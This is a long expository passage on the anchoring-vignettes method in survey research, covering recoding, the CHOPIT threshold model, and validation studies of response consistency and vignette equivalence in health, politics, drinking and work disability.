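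The recoded variable can contain some DIF even if the two assumptions hold, contrary to what King and colleagues write, because people's categories can differ in width. Suppose a vignette has a level of 50. Eva uses "some say" for everything from 40 to 70, and Femi uses it only for 45 to 55. Eva is at 65, so she gives herself the same answer as the vignette and gets a 2. Femi is at 60, which he puts in the next category, so he gets a 3. The recoding ranks him above her although his level is lower. A strict inequality is safer, because someone who rates themselves below Moses does have a lower level than Moses, apart from random error. In *Credible Comparisons Using Interpersonally Incomparable Data*, Wand (2013) derived the assumptions that such comparisons need and proposed another scale.

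### Ties and misordered vignettes

Respondents often give several vignettes the same rating or put them in an unexpected order. *anchors*, Wand, King and Lau's paper on software for the method, gives the general rule. The researcher checks which of the 2*J* + 1 conditions hold for the person's answers, and if more than one holds, the code becomes a range from the lowest of them to the highest. With two vignettes, where the researcher expects *z*₁ < *z*₂, some of the possibilities are as follows.

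| Answers | Conditions that hold | Code |
|---|---|---|
| *z*₁ < *y* < *z*₂ | Between the vignettes | 3 |
| *y* < *z*₁ = *z*₂ | Below the lower vignette | 1 |
| *y* = *z*₁ = *z*₂ | Equal to each vignette | 2 to 4 |
| *z*₂ < *z*₁ < *y* | Above the higher vignette | 5 |
| *y* = *z*₂ < *z*₁ | Below the lower vignette, equal to the higher one | 1 to 4 |
| *z*₂ < *y* < *z*₁ | Below the lower vignette, above the higher one | 1 to 5 |

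If two vignettes are tied or reversed, the answers still give a single code as long as the person's own rating is above or below both. In the last row, however, the code could take any value, so the researcher learns nothing from the answers. Of the 13 possible arrangements with two vignettes, nine give a single code and four give a range.

In 2004 King and colleagues divided each range equally, so a person with a code of 2 to 4 counted as one third in each of those categories. King (2007) calls this "wrong, but simple" in his lecture slides, *Anchoring Vignettes for Interpersonally Incomparable Survey Responses*. Equal division spreads people evenly across their range even if nearly everyone similar to them has the same code, which makes groups look more varied than they are.

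King and Wand (2006) developed a better method in *Comparing Incomparable Survey Responses*, along with ways to evaluate and choose vignettes. Their model, a censored ordered probit, uses the whole sample to estimate how likely each code is for a person with given characteristics, such as age and education. It then splits each person's weight among the codes in their range in proportion to those probabilities. For example, if a woman's range is 2 to 3, and people with her characteristics are three times as likely to have a code of 2 as a code of 3, she counts as three quarters of a person at 2 and one quarter at 3.

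Wand and colleagues also consider a worst case, in which they allocate the ranges so that people bunch together as much as possible. They measure bunching by entropy,

*H* = −Σ *p*ⱼ ln *p*ⱼ,

where *p*ⱼ is the share of people with code *j*. Entropy is zero if everybody has the same code and reaches its maximum, ln(2*J* + 1), if people are spread evenly over all the codes. A set of vignettes that still has high entropy in the worst case is good at telling people apart.

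Their example shows how much the choice matters. In a survey of 3,500 people, respondents rated how free six hypothetical people were to express themselves without fear of government reprisal. Kay publishes criticism in newspapers and sees little reason to expect reprisal. Michael tells anyone his opinions and knows that people frown on criticism, but he doesn't expect punishment. The designers meant Kay to be freer than Michael, but only 24% of respondents rated her as freer, while 32% rated Michael as freer and 44% gave them the same rating. Among the 3,267 people who used at least two different ratings for the vignettes, only 773 never reversed the intended order of the six. When Wand and colleagues swapped Kay and Michael in the assumed order, along with another pair that respondents tended to reverse, the number rose to 1,246.

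Using more vignettes can leave more respondents with a range instead of a single code. With four of the six vignettes, 1,013 of the 3,500 respondents had a range, and with all six, almost twice as many did. When Wand and colleagues kept only three well-separated vignettes, their treatment of the ranges made little difference, except in the worst-case allocation.

### The threshold model

Recoding requires everyone to rate the vignettes, which makes the survey longer, and a careless reversal can turn a useful answer into a range. King and colleagues therefore also developed a statistical model called CHOPIT (compound hierarchical ordered probit). It extends ordered probit, a standard regression for answers in ordered categories.

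The model starts with the respondent's own latent level,

*μ*ᵢ = *X*ᵢ*β* + *η*ᵢ,

where *X*ᵢ contains characteristics such as country, age, sex and education, *β* contains their effects, and *η*ᵢ stands for everything else that makes people's levels differ. It takes several questions about the same thing to estimate *η*ᵢ separately, so with a single question the model leaves it out. People perceive their own level with a random error,

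*Y*\*ᵢ = *μ*ᵢ + *ε*ᵢ,

where *ε*ᵢ is normal with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. They choose category *k* if the perceived level lies between two of their thresholds:

*y*ᵢ = *k* if *τ*ᵢ₍ₖ₋₁₎ ≤ *Y*\*ᵢ < *τ*ᵢₖ.

Ordinary ordered probit gives everyone the same thresholds. In CHOPIT they depend on a person's characteristics *V*ᵢ, which may be the same ones as in *X*ᵢ:

*τ*ᵢ₁ = *γ*₁*V*ᵢ

*τ*ᵢₖ = *τ*ᵢ₍ₖ₋₁₎ + exp(*γ*ₖ*V*ᵢ) for the later thresholds.

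The exponential is always positive, which keeps the thresholds in order. Each threshold builds on the one before, so *γ*₁ shifts all of them by the same amount. The other coefficients make individual categories wider or narrower, so the model can represent a stretch or a difference between groups at only one end of the scale.

For the vignettes, person *i* perceives the level *θ*ⱼ with an error *e*ᵢⱼ, which has a variance of *σ*², and answers using the same thresholds:

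*Z*\*ᵢⱼ = *θ*ⱼ + *e*ᵢⱼ

*z*ᵢⱼ = *k* if *τ*ᵢ₍ₖ₋₁₎ ≤ *Z*\*ᵢⱼ < *τ*ᵢₖ.

*θ*ⱼ has no subscript *i* because vignette equivalence means that the vignette's level is the same whoever reads it. Response consistency means that each person applies the same thresholds to self-ratings and vignette ratings, so the same *γ* coefficients determine the thresholds for both. The software finds the coefficient values that make the whole set of answers most likely.

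The two halves of the model share only the *γ* coefficients, so they don't need the same respondents. A survey can give each of four vignettes to a different quarter of the sample, which adds about one question per interview. In principle, a single vignette is enough to estimate the model. King and colleagues usually used five to seven, but found that two or three well-chosen ones brought much of the benefit. The best vignettes describe levels close to the respondents' own. As the guide notes, a vignette about a person who can run 500 miles in a day is useless for measuring mobility, because everyone will give that person the top rating.

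### Why ordered probit can't separate levels from thresholds

With one question and no *η*ᵢ, the chance that a person answers in category *k* or lower is

*P*(*y*ᵢ ≤ *k*) = Φ(*τ*ᵢₖ − *X*ᵢ*β*),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The threshold and the latent level appear only as a difference. Suppose that people in one country have levels one unit higher than people in another, and that all their thresholds are one unit higher too. The two ones cancel, so both countries give the same distribution of answers. Ordered probit assumes that the thresholds are equal, so it will report that the levels are equal as well.

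King and colleagues simulated this situation with 1,000 artificial data sets of 2,000 respondents each. Ordered probit estimated no difference between the countries, while CHOPIT estimated the true difference of one. But they generated the data from CHOPIT itself, so the simulation shows only that the method works when its assumptions are correct.

The vignettes help because the corresponding chance for them is

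*P*(*z*ᵢⱼ ≤ *k*) = Φ((*τ*ᵢₖ − *θ*ⱼ)/*σ*).

Since *θ*ⱼ is the same in both countries, a difference between their vignette ratings must come from the thresholds. Once we know how the thresholds differ, we can use self-ratings to work out how the levels differ. Kapteyn, Smith and van Soest (2007) make the same point in terms of the coefficients in *Vignettes and Self-reports of Work Disability in the US and The Netherlands*, which applies a version of the model to work-limiting health problems. Self-ratings identify only the difference between *β* and *γ*₁, while vignette ratings identify *γ*₁ by itself.

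### Say in government in China and Mexico

King and colleagues tried both methods on the clean-water vignettes in June 2002, with 430 respondents from two provinces in China and 551 from three in Mexico. Mexican voters had recently removed the long-ruling Institutional Revolutionary Party (PRI) in an election that observers widely judged free and fair, while China had held no comparable election. Yet the Chinese respondents reported having more say in government than the Mexican respondents did.

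Recoding the answers reversed the ranking. Forty percent of the Chinese respondents rated their own say below that of Moses, a vignette character who can't vote and suffers in silence.

The statistical models gave the same result after controlling for age, sex and education. In ordered probit, the coefficient for China was 0.670 (standard error 0.082), which would mean that Chinese respondents had considerably more say than Mexican ones. In CHOPIT it was −0.364 (standard error 0.090). The threshold coefficients explain the reversal. The Chinese threshold between "no say at all" and "little say" was 1.059 units lower than the Mexican one, so Chinese respondents needed much less influence before they would say they had a little. Subtracting this threshold difference from the CHOPIT coefficient gives −0.364 − (−1.059) = 0.695, close to the 0.670 that ordered probit had attributed entirely to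 a difference in actual say. The figures don't match exactly because the other thresholds differed by other amounts. Education had a coefficient of 0.020 in both models, so the correction didn't change a result that had little to do with the thresholds.

The estimated levels of the five vignettes were in the intended order, from 1.284 for Alison to 0.621 for Moses, although the model did not constrain their order. King and colleagues take this as some evidence that respondents understood the question as intended. But the gap between Alison and Moses is only 0.663, and the standard deviation of people's errors in perceiving a vignette was about 0.79. If those estimates are right, about 28% of respondents would perceive Moses as having *more* say than Alison. These errors largely average out when we compare hundreds of people, but they make any one person's code unreliable. Some of the Chinese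 respondents who put themselves below Moses may have misjudged him.

Nobody can directly measure how much say people have in government, so the case for the reversal rests on what we know about the two political systems. That is strong evidence about which country should rank higher, but it is only one comparison, and the researchers knew the right answer in advance. Any adjustment that lowered China's ratings enough would have passed the test. Vignette equivalence may also fail, since a description of an opposition candidate on the way to victory may mean something different to people who have never seen such an election.

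### Eyesight in China and Slovakia

An outside measurement is a better test, and King and colleagues had one for eyesight. In WHO surveys of 9,484 people in China and 1,183 in Slovakia, interviewers asked how much difficulty people had in the last 30 days in recognising someone they knew across the road, on a scale from "none" to "extreme/cannot do". A random half of the respondents rated eight vignettes, including one about Angela, who needs glasses to read newsprint but easily recognises faces from 10 metres away. A random half also took a Snellen eye test, identifying which way the letter E faced in rows of shrinking size.

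The test result is the distance at which someone with normal sight would see as well as the respondent does at 6 metres. In all three rows below, a higher number means worse eyesight.

| | Slovakia | China | Slovakia minus China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eye chart (metres) | 8.006 | 10.780 | −2.774 |
| Ordered probit | 0.660 | 0.673 | −0.013 |
| CHOPIT | 0.286 | 0.749 | −0.463 |

The Chinese respondents had clearly worse eyesight than the Slovaks on the eye chart, which King and colleagues attribute partly to a lack of glasses and poorer health care. Ordered probit estimated practically no difference (−0.013, with a standard error of 0.053), while CHOPIT estimated a large difference in the same direction as the chart. According to King and colleagues, the Slovaks had higher standards for their own sight, so they were quicker to report a problem.

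The published estimates show a near tie before the correction, with China very slightly worse, and a clear difference after it. *Anchoring Vignettes* overstates this result when it says that the uncorrected answers ranked the countries in exactly the reverse order. The result is still good evidence for the method, because the eye chart doesn't depend on how people use the answer categories. But the chart and the model have different units, so the comparison confirms only the direction of the correction. We couldn't tell from it whether CHOPIT had made the gap twice as large as it should be. Eyesight is also unusually concrete, and people may agree more closely on what Angela can see than on how much say Jane has.

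### People with the same characteristics

In CHOPIT, thresholds vary only with the characteristics in *V*ᵢ. If those are country, age, sex and education, two Mexican women of the same age and schooling get the same thresholds, even if one is as generous as Ana and the other keeps to the middle of the scale like Ben. The guide says that the model works only if the survey contains variables that predict how people set their thresholds. If it doesn't, the guide recommends giving everybody the vignettes and recoding the answers.

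The limit affects estimates for individuals most. To estimate one person's level, King and colleagues start from the model's prediction for people with the same characteristics and move it part of the way toward the level the person's own answer suggests. This shrinkage is a sensible way to use a single noisy answer. But if a woman gives an unusually high rating because she rates generously, the model can only attribute the rating to an unusually high level.

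King and colleagues left out personal differences in thresholds because including them would have made the computation difficult and prevented researchers from giving the vignettes and the question about oneself to separate samples. A person's generosity as a rater can be measured only from that person's own ratings. Leaving these differences out means assuming that people's ratings of themselves are unrelated to their ratings of the vignettes once *V*ᵢ is taken into account. Generous raters violate this assumption because they give high ratings to both. If a survey has enough people with identical characteristics, researchers can check the assumption by looking for a correlation within each group of identical people.

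Kapteyn and colleagues relaxed the restriction by adding a personal term to the first threshold,

*τ*ᵢ₁ = *γ*₁*X*ᵢ + *u*ᵢ,

where *u*ᵢ follows a normal distribution. Because the later thresholds build on the first, a person with a high *u*ᵢ has high thresholds throughout. Each of their American and Dutch internet respondents rated 15 vignettes, which gave them plenty of evidence on individual habits. The standard deviation of *u*ᵢ was 3.62, on a scale where unmeasured differences in people's own work disability had a standard deviation of 10 and errors in judging a vignette had one of 5.51. These figures imply that two vignette ratings by the same person have a correlation of about 0.3 that measured characteristics don't explain. The remaining correlation between vignette ratings and people's ratings of themselves was much weaker, at 0.08. When Kapteyn and colleagues removed *u*ᵢ from the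 model, their comparison of the two countries hardly changed. Personal generosity mostly averages out in a comparison of countries, so CHOPIT can do reasonably well there even if it is wrong about individuals.

Van Soest and Voňková (2012) ran a more demanding test in *Testing Parametric Models Using Anchoring Vignettes against Nonparametric Alternatives*, using the recoding to check CHOPIT. If the model is right, it should predict how many people rate themselves below all the vignettes, level with the lowest one, and so on. They compared these predictions with the answers of about 4,370 people aged 50 and over in eight European countries, who had rated themselves and three vignettes on each of six aspects of health.

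The original model failed every version of the test for all six aspects of health. The extended model, which adds the personal term *u*ᵢ, did better. It did well on concentration and memory, failed on breathing, mobility and sleep, and passed only some of the coarser tests on pain and depression. But it failed for every aspect of health when van Soest and Voňková tested the fit separately for southern and northern countries, or for different levels of education, which are the kinds of groups researchers use the model to compare.

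But the failures were usually small in practical terms. For breathing, 83.8% of southern respondents and 63.8% of northern ones rated their own problems as milder than those in any vignette, and the extended model predicted 83.0% and 65.9%. With thousands of respondents, a test can detect an error of two percentage points that makes no difference to the conclusion. The model got some details wrong. For sleep, it predicted that slightly more southerners than northerners would rate themselves level with the mildest vignette (10.6% against 10.3%), when far fewer did (7.3% against 12.2%). But its results generally matched those of the recoding on which group was healthier. Both methods depend on response consistency and vignette equivalence, so their agreement doesn't test those assumptions.

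The extended model gives each person their own shift but not their own stretch, because *u*ᵢ moves all the thresholds by the same amount. It still predicts a person's stretch from their measured characteristics. Someone like Ben, who squeezes his ratings into the middle of the scale, will get thresholds that are too close together unless other people of his age, sex, education and country do the same. The simple formula with two vignettes gives every person their own shift and stretch, but it treats each rating as free of error.

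## Whether respondents rate vignettes as the method requires

The eye-chart comparison was encouraging, but getting the direction right for two countries doesn't show that respondents satisfy response consistency and vignette equivalence. Researchers have tested these assumptions mostly by using measurements that don't depend on how people use the scale, and by comparing each person's ratings of different vignettes.

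### Judging oneself and judging others

Response consistency can fail when people have a reason to rate themselves differently from strangers. A man who stopped working at 58 may feel pressure to describe his health as poor, or may need to in order to claim a disability benefit, but he gains nothing by exaggerating the problems of someone in a vignette. Economists call such exaggeration of one's own problems justification bias. Bago d'Uva, Lindeboom and colleagues (2009), in *Slipping Anchor?*, doubted that vignettes could correct this bias and looked for it in the English Longitudinal Study of Ageing, a survey of people aged 50 and over.

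In 2006–07 the survey asked a random third of its participants to fill in a form rating themselves and three vignettes on each of six aspects of health. Bago d'Uva and colleagues used answers about cognition (difficulty with concentrating or remembering things) from 1,782 people and about mobility from 1,280 people aged 60 and over. The same people had also taken tests. For cognition, interviewers asked them for the date, had them recall ten words immediately and again after a delay, and gave them a minute to name as many animals as they could. Other tasks covered attention, arithmetic and understanding the label on a packet of aspirin. For mobility, interviewers timed a walk of eight feet and asked about 16 specific tasks, such as climbing a flight of stairs or picking up a coin.

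These measurements give a second way to estimate thresholds. Suppose two groups have the same test scores, but one reports more trouble with memory. If the scores capture every real difference between the groups, the difference in their reports must come from how they use the answer categories. The researchers can then compare the thresholds people apply to themselves with those they apply to vignettes. If response consistency holds, the two sets should match, apart from sampling error. They didn't match for cognition (*p* = 0.003) or mobility (*p* < 0.001).

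The comparison depends heavily on the test scores. If working people concentrate better in ways that the tests don't measure, they will report fewer problems than other people with the same scores, and the analyst will mistake this for a difference in thresholds. But an unmeasured advantage of *δ* lowers all the estimated thresholds by the same amount, so it doesn't affect the distance between them:

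(*τ*₂ − *δ*) − (*τ*₁ − *δ*) = *τ*₂ − *τ*₁.

Bago d'Uva and colleagues therefore added a weaker test, which compares only the distances between thresholds. Cognition passed (*p* = 0.287) and mobility failed (*p* = 0.026). Passing doesn't establish response consistency, because people who judge themselves more harshly than others by the same amount at every threshold would also pass. Such a uniform shift is probably the most natural way for the assumption to fail.

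The results for work status fit justification bias, at least for cognition. Judging by the test scores, people under 65 who weren't working set the first threshold for their self-ratings 0.398 units higher than those who were (standard error 0.149), so they were more inclined to report at least a moderate problem. Their vignette ratings showed no such tendency (−0.059, standard error 0.062). But the pattern didn't appear for mobility, although trouble moving around is a common reason for leaving work. The cognition result could also have arisen because the tests missed some of the cognitive advantages of people with jobs.

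The most striking mismatch involved ethnicity and mobility. White respondents rated their own mobility more optimistically than their measurements warranted, and rated the people in the vignettes more pessimistically. A correction based on the vignettes would treat them as harsh raters and raise their scores, when it should lower them. But the sample was 98.8% white, so they were compared with only about 15 people.

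### Students and their drinks

*Validating the Use of Vignettes for Subjective Threshold Scales* (Van Soest, Delaney and colleagues, 2007) examines drinking, which a single number can describe more fully. About 3,500 students at University College Dublin completed the online survey. Those who had drunk alcohol in the past year stated how many drinks they had on a typical drinking day and rated their own drinking on a scale from "mild" to "extreme". They also rated four vignettes about students, such as John or Mary, who have a certain number of drinks on a night out.

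The table shows the percentage who chose "some cause for concern" or a worse category. Each row matches students with vignettes about people who drink roughly as much as the students do.

| Student's typical number of drinks | Own drinking | Similar vignette, rated by these students | Same vignette, rated by all students |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | 7.8 | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| 5–6 | 26.2 | 16.3 | 23.9 |
| 7–9 | 52.5 | 58.2 | 75.8 |
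| 10 or more | 77.7 | 73.0 | 92.4 |

The heaviest drinkers were about as lenient with the person in the vignette as with themselves, and much more lenient than students in general. The two ratings matched less well among students who had five or six drinks. They were more likely to call their own drinking worrying than the vignette person's, but also more likely to call it mild (18.7% against 7.8%). The vignettes don't mention how often the person drinks, while the students knew whether they had five drinks every night or only at Christmas, so the difference may have little to do with double standards.

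To test response consistency formally, van Soest and colleagues had to assume that the number of drinks captures every difference in students' underlying level of drinking that is related to their age, sex, nationality and other characteristics. On that assumption, they too rejected response consistency. They attributed the rejection to the assumption, because the number of drinks on a typical day doesn't show how many days a student drinks. When they compared models using the Akaike information criterion, which rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters, the best model kept response consistency and dropped the assumption about the number of drinks.

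Both studies found a mismatch between self-ratings, vignettes and an outside measure, but the researchers interpreted it differently. Van Soest and colleagues' interpretation is reasonable for a measure with an obvious gap. It also shows that response consistency is hard to refute, because a researcher can always say that the outside measure is incomplete.

Their more practical evidence is that the correction brought the ratings closer to the drink counts. The model used students' characteristics to predict levels for both self-ratings and drink counts, and the correction raised the correlation between the two sets of predictions from 0.915 to 0.962. When unmeasured differences between students were included, the correlation rose from 0.635 to 0.743. In the journal version of *Slipping Anchor?*, Bago d'Uva and colleagues (2011) argue that such improvements are helpful but don't establish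 that vignettes have correctly identified how people use the scale. A correction may be wrong about some groups and still raise the correlation across the whole sample.

### Deaton's objection

The economist Angus Deaton raised a more basic doubt about comparisons between countries in *Comment on "Work Disability, Work, and Justification Bias in Europe and the United States"* (2011), a response to a chapter by Kapteyn, Smith and van Soest. Americans and Europeans had rated their own disability similarly, but Americans rated the people in vignettes as less disabled. The chapter concluded that Americans have tougher standards for everyone, including themselves, and so must have more disability than they report. Deaton offered another explanation, that the self-ratings are accurate and Americans are tougher only on other people.

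If everyone underestimated other people's problems by the same amount, corrected levels would all be wrong by that amount, but comparisons between countries would be unaffected. The method can therefore compare countries even if people don't empathize fully with others, as long as they empathize equally across countries. Deaton sees no reason to find this assumption more plausible than the assumption that self-ratings are comparable in the first place. Measuring empathy with another set of vignettes wouldn't help, because those vignettes would need vignettes of their own, and so on.

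Deaton suggests a test in which people rate others with exactly the same condition as themselves. The Dublin survey comes close to this, and the heavy drinkers largely passed. But Deaton also mentions that he became much more sympathetic to other people's joint pain after his own hip replacement. If experiencing a condition makes people sympathetic to it, those who have it will pass the test, but those who don't may still judge it more harshly in others than they would in themselves.

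Heavier drinkers were more lenient even about drinking much less than their own, so their leniency doesn't seem limited to fellow heavy drinkers. In the lightest drinking vignettes, 75.0% of all students called two or three drinks "mild", but only 59.7% of those who had one to four drinks themselves did so. Given the size of each group, more than 80% of the heavier drinkers must have called it mild. This looks like a general difference in thresholds, which is good evidence against Deaton's explanation in the case of drinking. The implications for disability are less clear, because a few sentences can't convey what someone's life is like as easily as a number of drinks can describe their evening.

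### Different pictures of the same person

Vignette equivalence fails when groups of readers perceive different levels in the same description. One of the English mobility vignettes is about Tom, who has a lot of swelling in his legs and has to make an effort to walk around his home. The description leaves out how long he has had the swelling and whether it will go away. Bago d'Uva and colleagues point out that groups may fill in such details differently and so rate different states. Translation adds to the difficulty. Deaton notes that English and French speakers use "happy" and "heureux" differently, even though the words are exact translations of each other.

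The simplest check is whether respondents put the vignettes in the expected order. In a survey of 1,765 Americans, Grol-Prokopczyk found that 89% did so for four health vignettes, counting ties as correct, and 79% did so for three vignettes about political influence. Most of the wrong orders for political influence swapped a person who doesn't contact the local official because it seems hopeless with one who writes a letter and gets a form letter back. Grol-Prokopczyk suggests that some people may find a form letter more offensive than no response. The check catches such reversals, but it misses large disagreements between groups about how healthy someone is if the groups still rank the vignettes in the same order.

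Bago d'Uva and colleagues devised a more sensitive test that needs at least two vignettes and no outside measurements. In their model, person *i* perceives vignette *j* at the level

*θ*ⱼ + *λ*ⱼ*X*ᵢ + random error,

where *X*ᵢ contains characteristics such as age and education. Vignette equivalence requires every *λ*ⱼ to be zero. The researchers have to set *λ* to zero for one vignette, because a group that perceives everybody as healthier gives the same ratings as a group with lower thresholds. They can then test whether groups perceive the same *distance* between that vignette and each of the others.

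They rejected this condition for both cognition (*p* < 0.001) and mobility (*p* = 0.001). Education mattered most. One cognition vignette describes Mary, who mislays her keys or glasses once a week but finds them within five minutes. Another describes Eve, who can't concentrate for more than 15 minutes and never finishes a task. One group with educational qualifications placed Eve 0.646 units further below Mary than people with no qualifications did (standard error 0.136). The true violations may be larger, since the test can't detect a misperception that affects all vignettes equally.

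Differences in random error could also explain a result like this. The model measures distances in units of random error and assumes that this error is equally large in every group. If educated people read the descriptions more carefully, they will separate Mary and Eve more reliably, and the model will record a larger distance even though everyone perceives the same levels on average. *An extended hierarchical ordered probit model robust to heteroskedastic vignette perceptions*, a paper on functional limitations, presents a model designed to allow for unequal errors. Either explanation is a problem for the standard correction, which assumes both equal perceptions and equal errors.

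### Evidence from larger surveys

The English samples were small, but a much larger study also found problems. *Promises and Pitfalls of Anchoring Vignettes in Health Survey Research* (2015) tested the health vignettes in two World Health Organization surveys with 52,388 respondents in ten countries, along with similar ones given to 4,528 people in the American Health and Retirement Study. It found encouraging results for response consistency but substantial violations of vignette equivalence, both between countries and between socioeconomic groups. The paper concludes that these vignettes, which are among the most widely used in the world, don't deliver comparable measures of health.

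*Use of anchoring vignettes to evaluate health reporting behavior amongst adults* found less support for response consistency. It analysed data on people aged 50 and over in eight low- and middle-income countries, using outside measures of mobility and cognition from the WHO's ageing study. Between countries, both response consistency and vignette equivalence failed. Within countries, vignette equivalence held in most of the African countries but not in Tanzania, and failed in most of the Asian countries but not in India. The failure between countries matters because vignettes became popular mainly as a way to compare countries.

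*A Hard Test of Individual Heterogeneity in Response Scale Usage* (2016) used vignettes in three nationally representative surveys in Qatar between 2013 and 2015. Even among Qatari citizens, an unusually homogeneous group, vignette ratings of economic well-being and political influence varied with age, sex, education and social class. The paper attributes this to differences in scale use and finds that ignoring them leads to misleading conclusions. A shared language and culture make it more likely that people understand the vignettes alike, but the method still assumes vignette equivalence. The violations between socioeconomic groups in the larger health surveys are a reason for caution about the results for education and class.

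Econometricians have also developed score tests that researchers can add to CHOPIT with a small change to the model. These tests fit the model with an assumption imposed, then calculate whether relaxing it slightly would noticeably improve the fit. They can test response consistency and vignette equivalence separately or together, and they performed well in simulations. They make checking much easier but can't remove the identification problem. A group that is uniformly stricter with itself than with others gives the same self-ratings as a group in worse health. Without an outside measure, a test can distinguish the two only by relying on assumptions about the form of the model.

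### Writing better vignettes

Some failures may come from the wording of particular vignettes. Bago d'Uva and colleagues blame phrases such as "often makes mistakes" and "some light household work", which are as open to interpretation as the answer categories the vignettes are supposed to correct. They recommend describing specific activities and how often problems occur, though this is easier for walking than for pain or depression. Added detail can also lead respondents to apply a different standard to the person described than to themselves. Someone with bad knees, for example, may find it hard to identify with a man whose trouble walking comes from swollen legs.

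Naming a disease in a vignette can bring other associations to mind, so the vignettes in *Predictors of self-rated health in older adults* describe general matters such as fatigue, pain and enjoyment of life without naming specific diseases. *Testing the construct validity of a health transition question* recommends combining several aspects of health in one vignette and reminding respondents to identify with the person described. Both may improve response consistency.

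Surveys commonly ask respondents to imagine that the person in a vignette is their own age, but people don't always do so. Grol-Prokopczyk describes an earlier study in Wisconsin in which older people rated health vignettes more harshly than younger people did. After correction, health appeared not to decline with age at all. Presumably the older respondents had pictured someone younger and applied a stricter standard than they would to themselves.

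In the survey of 1,765 Americans, Grol-Prokopczyk tried two remedies. Half of the respondents read short instructions describing the characters as people their age, and the other half read vignettes that gave each character an age close to the respondent's own. The two versions produced practically the same ratings, and older people did not rate the vignettes significantly more harshly in either. This suggests that both remedies work, but no group received the old wording for comparison. The survey was also online, whereas the Wisconsin study had used long instructions over the telephone, so the improvement may have had other causes.

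The same experiment randomly gave the characters male or female names. Matching a character's sex to the respondent's should help response consistency, but men and women then no longer rate the same person. If people think a man with a certain complaint is sicker than a woman with the same complaint, matching will distort comparisons between the sexes. Male characters got slightly lower health ratings (−0.060, standard error 0.027), mainly because of one vignette that mentioned headaches. Without it, the difference was no longer statistically significant. Women gave higher ratings than men (0.143, standard error 0.027), whatever the character's sex. Grol-Prokopczyk concludes that matching is optional as long as the vignettes avoid conditions that people associate with one sex. That may not hold for other topics, since the Dublin students considered the same amount of drinking more excessive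 when the drinker had a woman's name.

Another approach is to replace most of the text with pictures. *Improving Anchoring Vignette Methodology in Health Surveys with Image Vignettes* (Hu, Lee and colleagues, 2022) compared the two formats in a cross-cultural experiment. With images, respondents answered much faster and distinguished the three levels of health more clearly. They also seemed to satisfy response consistency better, and the correction worked about as well as with text. But different groups still interpreted the vignettes differently, so although pictures avoid some translation problems, they don't ensure that people in different countries see the same degree of ill health in them.

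### Corrections that are partly wrong

A flawed correction still helps if the error it leaves is smaller than the original one. Let *s* be the difference between two groups' self-ratings at the same latent level, and *v* the difference between their ratings of the same vignettes, whether *v* comes from thresholds, empathy or a different understanding of the vignettes. The correction changes the error in comparing the groups from *s* to *s* − *v*.

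The English data on cognition show how much this can vary between groups. Bago d'Uva and colleagues estimated the difference in the first threshold in two ways. The first column of numbers in the table gives their estimate from the cognitive tests, which corresponds to *s* if the tests are a good guide. The second gives their estimate from the vignettes, which corresponds to *v*. A positive number means that a group more readily reports at least a moderate problem.

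| Groups compared | From tests | From vignettes | Left after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some qualifications and none (one of two groups) | −0.147 | −0.156 | 0.009 |
| Aged 75 and over, and under 55 | 0.567 | 0.132 | 0.435 |
| Not working and working, under 65 | 0.398 | −0.059 | 0.457 |
| White and ethnic minority | −0.189 | 0.663 | −0.852 |

The correction removes nearly all of the estimated error for education, about a quarter of it for age and none for work status. For ethnicity, it makes a small error much larger. These estimates are imprecise, especially for ethnicity, where the comparison group has only about 20 people. The success with education is surprising because vignette equivalence failed most clearly there. Bago d'Uva and colleagues think the method may still move differences by education in the right direction, even though it isn't strictly valid.

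The results of the drinking survey are also mixed. Foreign students' self-ratings were 0.223 units below Irish students' before the correction and 0.573 below after it. In the model of drink counts, the difference was 0.838. If the units are comparable, the correction closed more than half of the gap between self-ratings and drink counts. For women compared with men, the corresponding figures were 0.271, 0.296 and 0.504, so the correction closed only about a tenth of the gap. However, drink counts may be a poor standard for comparing the sexes, because the same number of drinks can be a bigger problem for a smaller person.

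Most surveys that use vignettes have no test scores or drink counts, so researchers can't tell which of these cases applies. They can, however, repeat the correction with different vignettes. If the two assumptions hold, the choice of vignettes should make no difference beyond random error. Voňková and Hullegie (2010), in *Is the anchoring vignettes method sensitive to the domain and choice of the vignette?*, did this for cognition, breathing and mobility with two waves of a European survey of older people, and found that the results for cognition depended on the choice.

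## What vignette corrections changed in comparisons of disability, life satisfaction and schooling

In several well-known survey puzzles, correcting the ratings with vignettes has often shrunk or reversed a gap between groups. The corrected result isn't necessarily more accurate, so it matters whether evidence other than the ratings supports it.

### Work disability in the Netherlands and the United States

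Far more Dutch people than Americans report a health problem that limits the paid work they can do. According to Kapteyn and colleagues, 36.8% of the Dutch and 17.6% of Americans aged 45 to 54 did so. Yet the Dutch didn't seem to be sicker. In the same age group, 11.1% of the Dutch and 19.1% of Americans reported that a doctor had diagnosed arthritis, and 3.3% and 6.8% reported diabetes. The main exception was emotional problems, which were more than twice as common among the Dutch.

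The researchers wrote 15 vignettes, five each about pain, emotional problems and heart disease. In the mildest pain vignette, Katie occasionally has back pain at work but has had none for several months. Among American respondents, 38.4% said she was not limited at all, compared with 24.9% of Dutch respondents. In the most severe pain vignette, Mark's back and legs hurt almost all the time, and 81.8% of the Americans and 61.2% of the Dutch called him severely or extremely limited.

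The Dutch therefore kept more to the middle of the scale. But the puzzle came from a yes-or-no question, where it makes no difference whether people consider someone like Mark "moderately" or "severely" limited. The answers depend on how serious a problem must be before people call it a limitation, and the Dutch had a lower threshold for that.

For people aged 51 to 64, the uncorrected model gave disability rates of 35.8% in the Netherlands and 22.7% in the United States. When Kapteyn and colleagues applied American thresholds to both countries, the Dutch rate fell to 28.3%. The size of the correction depended heavily on which vignettes they used.

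| Vignettes used | Dutch rate (%) | American rate (%) | Gap (points) | Share of the original gap due to scale use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.8 | 22.7 | 13.1 | |
| All 15 | 28.3 | 22.8 | 5.5 | 58% |
| Emotional problems | 24.3 | 22.8 | 1.5 | 89% |
| Pain | 28.2 | 22.8 | 5.4 | 59% |
| Heart disease | 32.9 | 22.8 | 10.1 | 23% |

The pattern makes sense, since people can disagree more about emotional problems than about heart disease. But the survey question covers any health problem, so none of the last three rows is clearly right. A more complicated model with separate thresholds for the three topics gave almost the same gap as all 15 vignettes together.

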